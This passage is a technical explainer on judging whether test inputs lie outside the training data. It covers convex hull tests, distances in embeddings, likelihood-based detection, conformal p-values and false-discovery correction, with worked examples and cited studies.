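Either answer comes with a proof that anyone can check. If the point is inside the hull, the proof is the set of weights. If it is outside, the proof is a linear inequality that holds for every training example but not for the test point. In the example above, the first feature never exceeds the second by more than 1 in training, so the same is true of any weighted average of the training examples. In the pair (6, 2) the difference is 4, so the pair is outside the hull.

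The hull lies within the bounding box, so a point that fails the range check fails the hull test too. A point in the hull can't have higher leverage than the highest-leverage training example, because leverage is a convex function. Neither leverage nor hull membership depends on the units of the features.

### Counterfactual questions about democracy

King and Zeng asked when historical data can answer "what if" questions in political science. Two models can fit the data equally well and still disagree outside its range, as a straight line and a gentle curve do. King and Zeng proved that if two models agree near the centre of the data and have limited slopes, the largest possible gap between their predictions grows in proportion to the distance from that centre. Far from the data, the answer may depend mostly on which model the researcher chose.

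They applied the hull test to a dataset that described countries by their form of government and five other characteristics, including trade openness and infant mortality. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were inside it. The data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects, but none that resembled Canada enough.

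King and Zeng then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, which gave 5,814 hypothetical cases. Only 28.4% were inside the hull. The share was 53.1% for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6% for the reverse. Researchers who estimated the effect of democracy from data like these were mostly extrapolating, usually without saying so.

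Critics proposed other measures, based on assumptions about how the data arose. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accepted that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but noted that observational data cannot test the assumptions. A point outside the hull can still be predictable if there is good reason to trust the model there, but that reason has to come from something other than the data.

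### Why ordinary inputs fall outside the hull in high dimensions

The convex hull test worked for a handful of country characteristics. With hundreds of features, nearly every new input falls outside the hull, even if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

Suppose a million training points and one new point all come from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The new point will be about 10 units from the centre. Along the line from the centre to the new point, the training points follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the chance that any of the million reaches as far as 10 is below 10⁻¹⁷. A flat boundary across that line, just short of the new point, would therefore almost certainly separate it from all the training points, which puts it outside their convex hull.

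Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) built a general argument on this effect in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They call a prediction interpolation if the input is inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation if it is outside. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. According to this theorem, as d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points approaches 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and 1 if N is above it. At 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ points.

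This statement is wrong about large N, though correcting it strengthens the argument. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, quote a theorem of Pivovarov that the hull fills the ball only once there are roughly d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions. The smaller threshold is instead the number of points one can draw before any of them is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. The number needed to fill the space also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a hypercube it is about 2.14^d, or 10³³ in 100 dimensions, which is still far more than any dataset contains.

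Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues counted how many images from the ordinary test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet fell inside the hull of the training images. They varied the number of dimensions by either keeping a central patch of each image or shrinking the whole image. With both methods, the share inside the hull fell exponentially as dimensions were added, and was negligible at well under the full number of dimensions.

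They also tested embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, keeping 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates at random:

| Test set | Inside the hull, 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet test images went from mostly inside the hull to almost entirely outside it, although neither the images nor their distribution changed. Finding that a test set lies outside the hull of its training data in hundreds of dimensions is therefore almost no evidence of distribution shift.

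Data that depend on relatively few underlying variables, such as images, can still have this problem. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions and found that the number of training points needed still grew exponentially. That number depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. When there are more dimensions than training examples, the hull has no volume. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) conclude in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that computing the hull is then useless, since a new point will almost never fall inside it.

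### Distance from the hull, and hulls in fewer dimensions

Even if every test image is outside the hull, some may be further outside than others. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far outside each test image was by finding the weighted average of training images closest to it. The weights have the same constraints as in the membership test, but the software now minimises the squared distance to the test image.

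All the CIFAR-10 test images were outside the convex hull of the training images. The farthest was about 3,500 units from the hull, or about 26% of the hull's diameter, which is the distance between the two most distant training images (13,621). Yousefzadeh describes classifying these images as extrapolation "to some moderate degree". However, comparing with the diameter makes the distance look small, because the diameter depends on the two most extreme images. The farthest test image's distance from the hull was 72% of the average distance between two training images (4,838).

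There is better evidence that the distance carries information. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work on MNIST that reduced each image to 100 numbers and measured its distance to each digit's hull. Those distances were enough to predict the right digit for more than 98.5% of test images.

As with the shells around noisy training images, the baseline for this distance should come from held-out images. If a supposedly out-of-distribution set is no further from the hull than the held-out images are, its distance provides no evidence of a shift. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, similarly distinguishes extrapolation within a model's scope from extrapolation beyond it. A shoe classifier extrapolates within its scope when it classifies a new photograph of a shoe and beyond its scope when it classifies a liver scan, though both images may be outside the hull.

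The other option is to compute the hull in fewer dimensions. A point outside the hull in ten of the coordinates is also outside it in the full space, because weights that reproduce a point in every coordinate also reproduce it in any subset of them. A point inside the hull in those ten coordinates may still be outside it in the full space.

Falling outside the hull is also more informative in ten dimensions, because it rarely happens to ordinary inputs. If the hull contains 90% of held-out images but only 20% of a new test set, the two sets clearly differ. The researcher should choose the coordinates before seeing the result, because trying enough sets of coordinates could produce almost any answer.

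Convex hulls seem useful for tabular data. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 classification datasets with 2 to 3,758 features and concluded that whether a test point lies inside or outside the hull is relevant to assessing how well a model generalises.

### Empty space inside the hull

The hull test can also make the opposite mistake and accept a point that resembles nothing in the training data. Programmers often encode the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:59 is next to 00:01. The centre of the circle doesn't correspond to any time. But if the training times are spread evenly around the clock, the centre is within the range of both coordinates, has the lowest possible leverage and is inside the convex hull. It passes all three checks, although it is a full radius from every training example.

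On images, too, the hull test can accept a bizarre input and reject a typical one. Averaging a training photograph of a cat with one of a truck, pixel by pixel, produces a double exposure that is inside the hull by definition, with a weight of one half on each photograph. An ordinary new photograph of a cat is almost certainly outside the hull.

A convex hull can contain gaps in the training data in low dimensions too. The diffusion models that learnt to draw circles were trained on 16 radii, whose hull is the interval from 5 to 20 pixels. Training on only the radii 5 and 20 would have given the same hull. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may predict better at a point just outside the hull but close to the data than at one inside it where training examples are sparse.

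To address this risk, King and Zeng paired the hull test with a measure of how many observations lay near each counterfactual. They divided the difference between two cases on each variable by that variable's range, averaged the results, and counted the cases as near each other if the average was at most 0.1. Among counterfactuals that changed autocracies to full democracies, even those inside the hull had on average only 8.2% of the data nearby.

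## Distances to the training data in a learned representation

King and Zeng could judge how near two countries were by averaging their differences on a few variables, because each variable meant something by itself. A single pixel means little by itself, so for images and text, researchers usually compare embeddings, which are the vectors that a neural network called an encoder produces from each input. They measure how far each test item's embedding is from those of the training data. The result depends on the distance formula, but usually more on the encoder.

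### Computing the scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an encoder and the layer to read. The usual choice is the penultimate layer, just before the network's output.
2. Prepare the training and test items in the same way and embed them all. For example, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, shrank the images from their small datasets to the lowest resolution among them before enlarging them again, so that resolution could not give the OOD images away.
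3. Decide whether to normalise the embeddings, usually by dividing each one by its length.
4. Choose a metric and compute a score for each test item.
5. Compute the same score for held-out items from the training distribution, since a distance of 0.4 or 40 means nothing by itself.

If the search covers only a sample of the training data, or uses an approximate method, it may miss the true nearest neighbour. That error can only make a test item look further away than it is, so an exact search of the full training set is worth running before reporting that the item is far from all the training data.

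Four scores are common. Let z be the embedding of the test item.

- The k-th nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from z to the k-th closest training embedding.
- The cosine distance between z and a training embedding t is 1 − z·t/(‖z‖‖t‖), which depends only on the angle between them. The score is the smallest such distance over the training set.
- The centroid distance is ‖z − μ‖, where μ is the mean of the training embeddings.
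- The Mahalanobis distance is D = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. It gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Leverage is the same measure on another scale, since h = (1 + D²)/n.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the training data form two clusters of five points, centred on (2, 8) and (8, 2). Each cluster consists of its centre and the four points one unit above, below, left and right of it. Of three test points, (1, 9) is at the edge of a cluster, (5, 5) is midway between the clusters, and (1, 4) is in the same direction from the origin as (2, 8) but half as far out.

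| Test point | Nearest neighbour | Cosine | Centroid | Mahalanobis, one centre | Mahalanobis, nearer of two centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9), edge of a cluster | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 5.66 | 1.32 | 2.24 |
| (5, 5), midway | 3.61 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 6.71 |
| (1, 4), half as far out | 3.16 | 0 | 4.12 | 5.61 | 6.52 |

The midway point is further from its nearest training point than the other two, but it lies at the mean, so both scores with a single centre rate it as perfectly typical. Cosine distance flags it but gives zero to (1, 4), because it ignores length. The last column uses a separate mean for each cluster and a covariance matrix computed within clusters, which is the most common form of Mahalanobis distance in OOD detection. This version flags both unusual points, but it requires known clusters, usually given by class labels.

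The choice of k matters too. The point (1, 9) has five neighbours in its own cluster, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is only 2.24 units away. Its sixth-nearest is in the other cluster, 9.22 units away, while the midway point's sixth-nearest is 4.24 units away. With k = 6, the ordinary point looks more unusual than the midway one. A sensible k is smaller than the smallest group of training items that should count as familiar. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. When verifying a test set, the distance at k = 1 is also worth computing, because it reveals a single near-copy in the training data that a larger k would hide.

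Sun and colleagues normalise each embedding to length 1, which makes the squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings twice their cosine distance, so both metrics rank neighbours identically. They compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on one network trained on CIFAR-10. For each score, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images and measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this share was 9% for Mahalanobis distance and 25% for nearest-neighbour distance. On LSUN, a set of scenes, it was 68% for Mahalanobis distance and 25% for nearest-neighbour distance.

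Some of the problems with Mahalanobis distance come from the length of the embeddings. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the score can rise and fall with length, so that OOD images with short embeddings look in-distribution, and that normalising the embeddings first fixes this. In the small example, normalising would instead make the score miss (1, 4). Computing the score both ways takes little compute.

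### The dissimilarity index

For data with named features, the dissimilarity index adjusts nearest-neighbour distance to the model under test. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, devised it for environmental maps, where a model learns from field samples and then predicts for whole continents. It takes four steps:

1. Standardise each feature, using its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
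2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model, for example the increase in error when its values are shuffled.
3. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points.

In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07.

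A point can have an index below 1 without being close to the data. In the two-cluster example, with equal importance for both features, the average distance between training points is 5.35. The gap between the clusters raises this average, so the midway point's index is only 0.67. That is still unusual, because every training point has an index of 0.19 relative to the others.

Meyer and Pebesma therefore set their cut-off from the training points' own indices, which they calculate using the distance from each point to the nearest one in a different cross-validation fold. If each fold were a whole cluster, every training point would have an index of at least 1.32, and the midway point would fall within the cut-off. This is intentional, because cross-validation would then have tested the model at even greater distances. So the index shows where the measured error should apply, which is not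 quite the same as showing whether an input is unfamiliar.

In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the accepted area closely matched the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside was considerably higher. But the simulated quantity followed the same rule across all of Europe, so the simulations could not test cases where the rule changes from place to place. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that computes the index.

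Weighting by importance ignores any feature that is constant in the training data. Shuffling such a feature changes nothing, so its importance is zero, however unusual its value is in a new place. The first step also fails, because the feature's standard deviation is zero. Neural networks can have a similar problem, which is harder to notice.

### Choosing the encoder

The most obvious encoder is the model under test, but its features may not capture the difference between the test input and the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of *Position* by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes a network that was trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then given images of dogs. The training task had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis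 distance had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that a random dog scored as more unusual than a random training-class image in 53.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that the same happens to whole domains. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict the diagnosis. Their theorem assumes that an input consists of domain features and class features that are independent of each other. Suppose training finds a representation that keeps everything needed to predict the class and otherwise compresses the input as far as possible. If all the training data come from one domain, this representation contains no information about the domain features.

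Ordinary training does not compress a representation that far, and Yang, Kar and colleagues say they did not measure the information directly, but their experiments show a large effect. They used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and slides of colon tissue. In each, they held out a third of the classes as in-domain OOD data and used unrelated image sets as out-of-domain OOD data. MNIST's handwritten digits should be easy to distinguish from colon slides, but nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a network fine-tuned on the slides missed 27% of the digits. The same kind of score in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that they used unchanged, missed none.

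The general-purpose encoder did worse on new classes in the same domain. These are average miss rates over ten of the datasets:

| Features used for nearest neighbours | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the training classes | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the training classes | 25.8% | 64.4% |

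Guessing would give a miss rate of 95%, so even the fine-tuned networks detected new classes poorly. Yang, Kar and colleagues used unchanged DINOv2 features to reject images from other domains, then used the fine-tuned network's features to examine the rest. With the ResNet-50, this cut the miss rate for other domains to 2.5% and left the rate for new classes at 64.3%.

The table leaves out a training set of rock photographs, for which the filter missed 52.5% of images from other domains. That set contained outliers, including a picture of a marble countertop, which raised the threshold. A few outliers can raise it so far that the filter accepts almost any input.

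Outside encoders also differ from one another. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted density models to CIFAR-10 embeddings from three encoders and tested them on three kinds of shift. With normalised embeddings, the AUROCs were:

| Encoder | House numbers (SVHN) | New object classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
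| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2's features were designed to stay stable when an image is blurred or noisy and, as expected, they change little when an image is corrupted. A researcher who used only DINOv2 to check a set of noisy photographs might therefore conclude that they were in-distribution, even if the tested model had never been trained on noisy images and failed on them.

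An outside encoder can also respond to differences that the tested model cannot use. For example, a model may convert every photograph to greyscale before processing it. An encoder that responds to colour could place tinted copies of the training photographs far from the originals, although the model processes nearly the same input for both. That distance would reflect a real difference in colour but could not explain the model's behaviour. Claims about the content of the test data therefore require an outside encoder that registers the relevant difference, while claims about how the model represents the inputs require the model's own features.

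A model's features depend on its training recipe as well as its data, and a more accurate model is not necessarily better for measuring distance. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ImageNet models, detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, and declined slightly above that (the correlation was only −0.08). The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the pairing of model and detector for 21%, far more than either the model or the detector alone. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also compress the feature space and increase the overlap between ordinary and OOD images.

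Distance scores depended less than confidence scores on whether the model classified the ordinary images correctly. The model's confidence in its top class separated correctly classified ordinary images from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.91, but this fell to 0.68 for misclassified ordinary images. For nearest-neighbour distance, the figures were 0.89 and 0.84. Confidence did worse on misclassified images because it partly measures whether the model is about to make a mistake.

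### The objection that distance answers another question

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than a poor choice of detector. In their view, feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, and predictive uncertainty measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

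For feature distance, Li and colleagues divided the error into parts. They first trained a linear classifier, called the Oracle, on embeddings of both in-distribution and OOD images, and tested it on held-out images. If the Oracle misclassifies these images, the embeddings may not contain the difference between the two groups. With the largest DINOv2 model and OOD images from classes not in the standard ImageNet set, the Oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot.

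Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the Oracle, mainly because it also counts directions unrelated to the shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with the new object classes made it worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs, so you can't know which directions to keep without seeing the OOD data first.

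Classifiers were sometimes uncertain about in-distribution inputs and confident about OOD ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure how to label them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which fit no ImageNet class, as about ordinary images. In language, the uncertainty scores of a model fine-tuned on MNLI missed about 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, about as many as guessing would miss.

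Much of this evidence comes from classifiers, whose training does little to preserve features that their own task doesn't need. It is therefore reasonable to try an encoder with broader training. Barkley and colleagues took unchanged features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and computed Mahalanobis distance with a single centre and no class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC rose from 0.864 for the smallest encoder to 0.970 for the largest. On two harder sets of new ImageNet-like classes, the largest encoder reached 0.865 and 0.908. The average difference on these two sets between Mahalanobis distance and a more elaborate detector was 0.093 with the smallest encoder but only 0.005 with the largest. With the language model Qwen3-4B, the same distance detected requests of an unfamiliar kind with an AUROC of 0.903.

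These results only partly answer the objection. An AUROC of 0.865 is ample evidence that two large sets differ, but it also means that in about one in seven random pairs of an ordinary and an OOD image, the ordinary image scores as more unusual. A researcher can reasonably use such distances to describe a test set, but they don't establish with certainty whether each item is OOD.

With a fixed test set, the researcher can also train the Oracle, a classifier that distinguishes test items from training items, which a deployed detector cannot do. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that some successful detection methods work by comparing the likelihood of an input under two datasets, and a classifier can estimate that comparison. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of training and test items and gives an item probability c of being a test item,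 then c/(1 − c) estimates the ratio of the test density to the training density. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out items from both sets.

The Oracle may separate the sets by something trivial, such as how the files were compressed. Even a meaningful difference between the distributions does not mean that individual test items lie outside the training data. In the earlier example, where the test process reversed the proportions of numbers above and below 1, the best possible classifier would have an AUROC of 0.90, although every test number lay inside the training support.

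### Why likelihoods do not avoid the problem

A generative model trained on the training data can estimate the probability density of any input, usually called its likelihood, without requiring a choice of distance. But a low likelihood is an unreliable sign that an input is out-of-distribution, because unfamiliar images often get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* recounts the best-known case, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this happens with several quite different kinds of generative model. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, a diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091 on the same two datasets, which means that an SVHN image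 got a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image in about 91% of pairs.

One reason is that a region can have high density but contain little probability. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that a model can place a tall, thin peak of density where OOD images lie. For example, a region 0.001 wide with a density of 10 contains only 1% of the probability, so about one sample in a hundred would fall there. If the other 99% is spread evenly over the rest of an interval of length 1, the density there is about 0.99, and points in the thin region have about ten times the likelihood of the others.

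A model's assumptions can also put density in the wrong place. A single Gaussian fitted to the two-cluster example would peak midway between the clusters. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) found a similar effect in a neural network trained on two clusters, with OOD points lying between them. With a single Gaussian as the assumed distribution of its hidden variables, the network gave in-distribution and OOD points similar likelihoods, and in a ten-dimensional version it gave the OOD points much higher ones. Using a distribution with several peaks largely solved the problem.

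Even if the density is known exactly, a change of coordinates can reverse which of two inputs looks more unusual. Suppose a quantity x is always positive and has density e^(−x). The density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.05 at x = 3, so 3 looks more unusual. If a researcher records log x instead, the density becomes xe^(−x), which is 0.09 at x = 0.1 and 0.15 at x = 3, so 0.1 now looks more unusual. The ratio of two densities, which the Oracle estimates, stays the same because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

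Li and colleagues give an example in which fitting the training data better makes a model worse at detecting OOD inputs. The training data follow a Gaussian centred on 0, and the OOD data follow one of the same width centred on 2. The exact training density separates them with an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model whose peak lies far to the left reaches 0.921, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers, and the OOD numbers tend to be larger.

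Some methods instead measure typicality, meaning whether an input belongs to the region that holds most of the probability. This is meant to rule out inputs like the centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian described earlier. But Li and colleagues point out that typicality depends on which property one measures. The centre has a highly unusual length, zero, even though the average of its coordinates, also zero, is ordinary.

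Likelihoods work better on embeddings than on pixels. Bhuyan combined likelihoods from three encoders and reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on each of four kinds of shift. However, the result still depends on the choice of encoder.

### Checks before reporting a distance

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the measurement with several encoders. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the rankings from Bhuyan's encoders correlated at only 0.17 to 0.39, so a second encoder adds information. If a test set is far from the training data under ResNet-50 but not under DINOv2, it may differ in texture or noise more than in content. The researcher should report every encoder tried, since picking the largest distance afterwards makes false alarms more likely.

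The next step is to compare test items with their closest training items, using both a random sample of test items and those with the smallest distances. If the neighbours of a supposedly new kind of animal include photographs of the same species, the animal isn't new, whatever its average distance. If the neighbours look like the test item but the distance is large, the encoder may be responding to something irrelevant, such as borders or image quality. With text, the closest items may share the test item's topic or length but not the reasoning it requires, in which case the encoder is unsuitable for supporting a claim about reasoning.

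Finally, the measurement needs controls. Known-inside controls are new items from the training distribution, prepared like the test items. Training items can't be used because each one's nearest neighbor would be itself, at a distance of zero. Known-outside controls should differ from the training data in the same way the test input is claimed to differ. For a claim about new classes, the researcher can remove one class from the reference data and from any fine-tuning of the encoder, then measure how far its items lie from the remaining data. For a claim about image quality, the researcher can blur held-out images.

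Bhuyan used a control of this kind, adding mild blur and noise to ordinary test images and recording how far the likelihood fell. Ranking six detectors by the size of this fall gave exactly the same order as ranking them by performance on the corrupted images. Those images also include blur and noise, so the agreement is weak evidence about other shifts, but the control identified DINOv2's weakness without an OOD dataset. If an encoder cannot separate the known-outside controls from the known-inside ones, a short distance between the real test set and the training data is not evidence that the test set is in-distribution.

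## Setting thresholds and stating statistical confidence

A large distance from the training data is evidence that an input is novel only if inputs from the training distribution are rarely that far away. Measuring how rarely requires a baseline of distances for such inputs, and a badly built baseline can make every input look novel.

### Building the baseline

The safest baseline comes from calibration items that the researcher sets aside before training the encoder or measuring any distances. The researcher then scores these items the same way as the test items, by comparing them with the remaining training items.

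If no items were set aside, the researcher can score each training item by its distance to the nearest other training item. If the search includes the item itself, every baseline distance is zero, and any new input that isn't an exact copy of a training item looks novel.

Mahalanobis distance has the same problem in a less visible form, because each training item is included in the mean and covariance used to score it. Suppose 1,000 training items have Gaussian embeddings in 500 dimensions. Their squared distances average 500, but those of new items from the same distribution average about 1,005. A trained encoder can cause a similar gap because it was fitted to the training items, and leaving an item out of the distance search doesn't undo that fitting.

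Duplicates also distort a leave-one-out baseline. If half the training photographs are re-uploads of one another, half the baseline distances will be close to zero, and a newly taken photograph will look more unusual than it is.

### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value expresses where a test score falls among n calibration scores, with higher scores meaning more unusual:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the test score) / (n + 1)

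Suppose there are 999 calibration items and 4 of them score at least as high as the test item. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the test item came from the training distribution, its score would be equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would be in the top five with probability 0.005. The 1 added to the numerator counts the test item itself. Without it, an item that outscored all 999 would get a p-value of zero, even though one in 1,000 items from the training distribution would do the same.

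With n calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 items can never give one below 0.01. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that if scores never tie, the probability that an ordinary item's p-value is at most β equals β rounded down to the nearest multiple of 1/(n + 1), so the guarantee is almost exact.

The argument assumes that the calibration items and the test item would be exchangeable if the test item were in-distribution, meaning that every ordering of them would be equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires the score to come from a procedure trained independently of the calibration data. A researcher who tries five encoders and keeps the one that gives the calibration items the shortest distances violates this requirement.

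Grouped data often break exchangeability too. If a researcher splits videos into frames and sets frames aside at random, most calibration frames will have a near-copy among the training frames, so an ordinary new video will look novel. Setting aside whole videos avoids this.

Leave-one-out scores are not quite exchangeable with the test score, because each training item is compared with n − 1 others while the test item is compared with n. The researcher can fix this by adding the test item to the pool and scoring all n + 1 items by their distance to the nearest of the other n. The formula then applies exactly if the encoder was not trained on these items.

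### What low and high p-values mean

A p-value of 0.005 means that items from the training distribution would score this high at most 0.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the test item came from the training distribution. It also doesn't prove that the item lies outside the support of that distribution, since some in-distribution items must have the highest scores.

That 0.5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual false alarm rate varies between sets. With 999 calibration items and a cut-off of 0.005, the rate follows a Beta(5, 995) distribution, so it exceeds about 0.9% in one calibration set in 20. With a cut-off of 0.05, the rate varies proportionally less, exceeding about 6.2% in one set in 20.

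Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration items, one such adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046. This increase seems acceptable for a researcher who has only one calibration set and will use it repeatedly.

A high p-value shows only that an item is not unusual by the chosen score, so the item may still be out-of-distribution. With a single-centre Mahalanobis distance, the point midway between the two clusters in the earlier example would get a p-value of 1, although no training point is near it.

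A high p-value is stronger evidence that a test item resembles the training data when the score reliably detects items that differ from it. Researchers can estimate this detection rate using controls known to be outside the training distribution. If 95% of these controls have p-values below 0.05, a test item with a p-value of 0.6 probably does not differ from the training data in the way the controls do. If only 20% of the controls fall below 0.05, a p-value of 0.6 is very weak evidence of this.

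### Correcting for many test items

A test set of 1,000 items will produce some low p-values by chance. Suppose 10 items are real outliers, all with p-values of 0.005 or less. About 5 of the other 990 will also fall below that cut-off, so about a third of the flagged items will be ordinary.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ordinary items among those flagged. For m test items and a target rate α, it has three steps:

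1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most rα/m.
3. Flag the r items with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 test items and a target of 10%, the item at rank r needs a p-value of at most r/10,000. The lowest p-value that 999 calibration items can give is 0.001, so the procedure could flag ten items that outscore the whole calibration set, but never one item alone. Flagging one alone would take a p-value of 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration items. An item with a p-value of 0.005 counts as a discovery only if at least 50 test items have p-values that low.

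All these p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the set contains few high scores, every test item gets a lower p-value. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) derives the joint distribution of the p-values for two ordinary test items from the items' ranks. It follows that the two p-values are equal with probability 2/(n + 2), about twice as often as independent ones would be.

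Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence, though the guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values into a single test of whether the test set contains any outliers, does not. In large samples, if the test set is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes an actual rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also derived a corrected version of Fisher's method.

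### What an empty region shows

Researchers often want to say simply that the training data contain nothing like the test item. If a region has probability q under the training distribution, the probability that none of n independent draws lands in it is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because ln 20 ≈ 2.996. An empty region therefore has probability at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 4.6/n with 99% confidence.

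If none of 10,000 random draws fall in a region, its probability is at most 0.0003, which can still mean many examples in a large dataset. For example, if a search of 10,000 random images from a collection of 200 million finds no sketches, the collection could still contain about 60,000 of them.

Draws that are not independent provide less evidence. If the 10,000 images are ten nearly identical frames from each of 1,000 videos, the limit is closer to 3/1,000.

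The researcher must also choose the region without looking at the training data. For example, the region containing everything except the 10,000 training points has probability 1 under a continuous distribution, even though no training point falls in it. Less obvious selection also matters. In *The limit distribution of the maximum probability nearest neighbor ball*, Györfi, Henze and Walk (2018) draw a ball around each training point that reaches to its nearest neighbour, and study the ball with the highest probability. That probability is typically near (ln n)/n, or 0.0009 for 10,000 points, and their bound puts it below about 0.0012 with 95% confidence. Someone who picked that ball because it contained no other training points, then applied the 3/n rule, would wrongly claim an upper limit of 0.0003.

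### The probability within the nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour distance also depends on the training data, so the argument for a fixed region does not cover it directly. But if the test point was chosen independently of the training data and the distances are continuous, the result is almost the same:

1. For each training point, consider the probability that a new draw would land at least as close to the test point as that training point did.
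2. Each of these n probabilities is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, wherever the test point lies.
3. The nearest training point has the smallest of them. The smallest of n independent uniform numbers exceeds m with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which is the Beta(1, n) distribution.

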